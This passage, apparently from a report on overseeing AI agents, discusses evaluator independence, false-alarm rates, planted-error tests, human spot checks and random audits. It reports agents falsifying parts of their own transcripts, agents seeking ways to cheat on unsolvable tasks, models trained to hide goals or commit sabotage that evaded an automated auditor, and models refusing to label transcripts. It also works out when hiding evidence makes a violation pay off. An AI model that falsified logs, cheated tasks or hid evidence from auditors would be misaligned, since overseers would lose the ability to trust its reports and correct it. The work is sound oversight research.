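Giving the evaluator and the agent separate parameters is a weaker safeguard. The evaluator then doesn't share all of the agent's flaws, as a copy would, but it can still learn the same misconceptions from similar data. Training the evaluator on different data addresses that problem more directly, but it is expensive, and an evaluator that lacks some of the agent's knowledge may be unable to follow the agent's work.

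More evaluators also raise more false alarms. If three evaluators each independently flag 5% of good work, and one alarm is enough to stop the work, they will stop 14% of the good work. Requiring two alarms reduces this to 0.7%, but it also lets more flaws through. If each evaluator misses 10% of flaws, the group then misses 2.8% of them instead of 0.1%, even when the misses are independent.

Refusals and confidentiality can limit the choice of evaluators. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 refused to label the transcripts for Hall and Thompson, who kept METR's original prompt and think a different wording might have worked. METR had a similar problem with GPT-5.6 Sol until OpenAI switched off the filters that block material about hacking. A company may also be reluctant to send confidential transcripts to a competitor's model.

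### Planted errors

A builder can plant errors in ordinary work and count how many the evaluators all miss. Suppose someone plants 300 errors, and each of three evaluators misses 10% of them. If the misses are independent, the expected number that all three miss is 0.3. If all three miss the same three or more errors, they very probably share a blind spot, because this would happen by chance in less than one in 200 tests. A reliable estimate therefore takes hundreds of planted errors, and someone with enough expertise has to create them and remove them afterwards.

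Redwood Research built a test of this kind from machine learning papers and their code. An auditor receives a paper and code that have a 50% chance of containing sabotage. It estimates the probability that they do and proposes up to five fixes. The fixes show whether it has found the flaw or is only suspicious. One planted flaw made a real effect disappear, which reversed the paper's main finding. The researchers gave the test to models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. A builder would also need to give the same flaws to several developers' models to find out which flaws they all miss.

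Tests with planted goals have exposed large gaps in automated auditing. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an agent built to investigate other models, which uncovered a hidden goal in 42% of its attempts on a model trained to keep that goal secret. In another experiment, Anthropic trained three models to commit sabotage. Its automated auditor's scores and report exposed only one of them. A human auditor caught the other two by reading some of the transcripts that the automated auditor had rated most concerning.

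These tests only cover flaws that somebody thought to plant. If the test designers share the evaluators' blind spot, every evaluator will pass. Flaws that nobody planted may also be harder to detect, as they were in the experiment by Wen, Zhong and colleagues.

### Human spot checks

Anthropic's saboteur experiment is good evidence that people can catch what an automated auditor misses. The human auditor read only transcripts that the AI had already rated as concerning, which is also a way to save people's time. *Reliable Weak-to-Strong Monitoring of LLM Agents* (Kale, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that sending only pre-flagged cases to people improved detection by about 15% at a 1% false-alarm rate.

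People who read only flagged cases cannot find misconduct that no AI evaluator flagged, so they also need to read some cases chosen at random. Random checks are an inefficient way to find rare problems. If one transcript in 1,000 contains serious misconduct, a person who reads 30 random transcripts a week has about a 3% chance each week of seeing an example.

Such checks may still deter misconduct. Market Business News' *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase* reports on an economic model by Joshua Gans and Richard Holden in which occasional random audits can deter every type of agent they consider. The audits work only if evidence of a violation survives attempts to hide it, the agent does not know in advance which actions they will cover, and the penalty in the agent's objective is large enough.

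Suppose a violation gains an agent 1 point and the penalty for being detected is 100 points. With a 2% chance of an audit, the expected penalty is 2 points, which outweighs the gain. If the agent can hide the evidence nine times out of ten with little effort, the expected penalty falls to 0.2 points and the violation becomes worthwhile. Gans and Holden also find that more frequent audits encourage the remaining violators to hide their actions more thoroughly, so a falling detection rate does not prove that misconduct has become rarer. Their model is theoretical, and a real agent might not weigh gains against penalties in this way.

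The Hugging Face agents had found ways to falsify parts of their own transcripts, though METR saw only small, obvious experiments. Spot checks therefore depend on logs that neither the agent nor its evaluators can alter. Gans and Holden also suggest giving an agent credit for stopping when it cannot complete a task safely. That might have helped here, since the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had mostly received tasks that could not be solved as intended.
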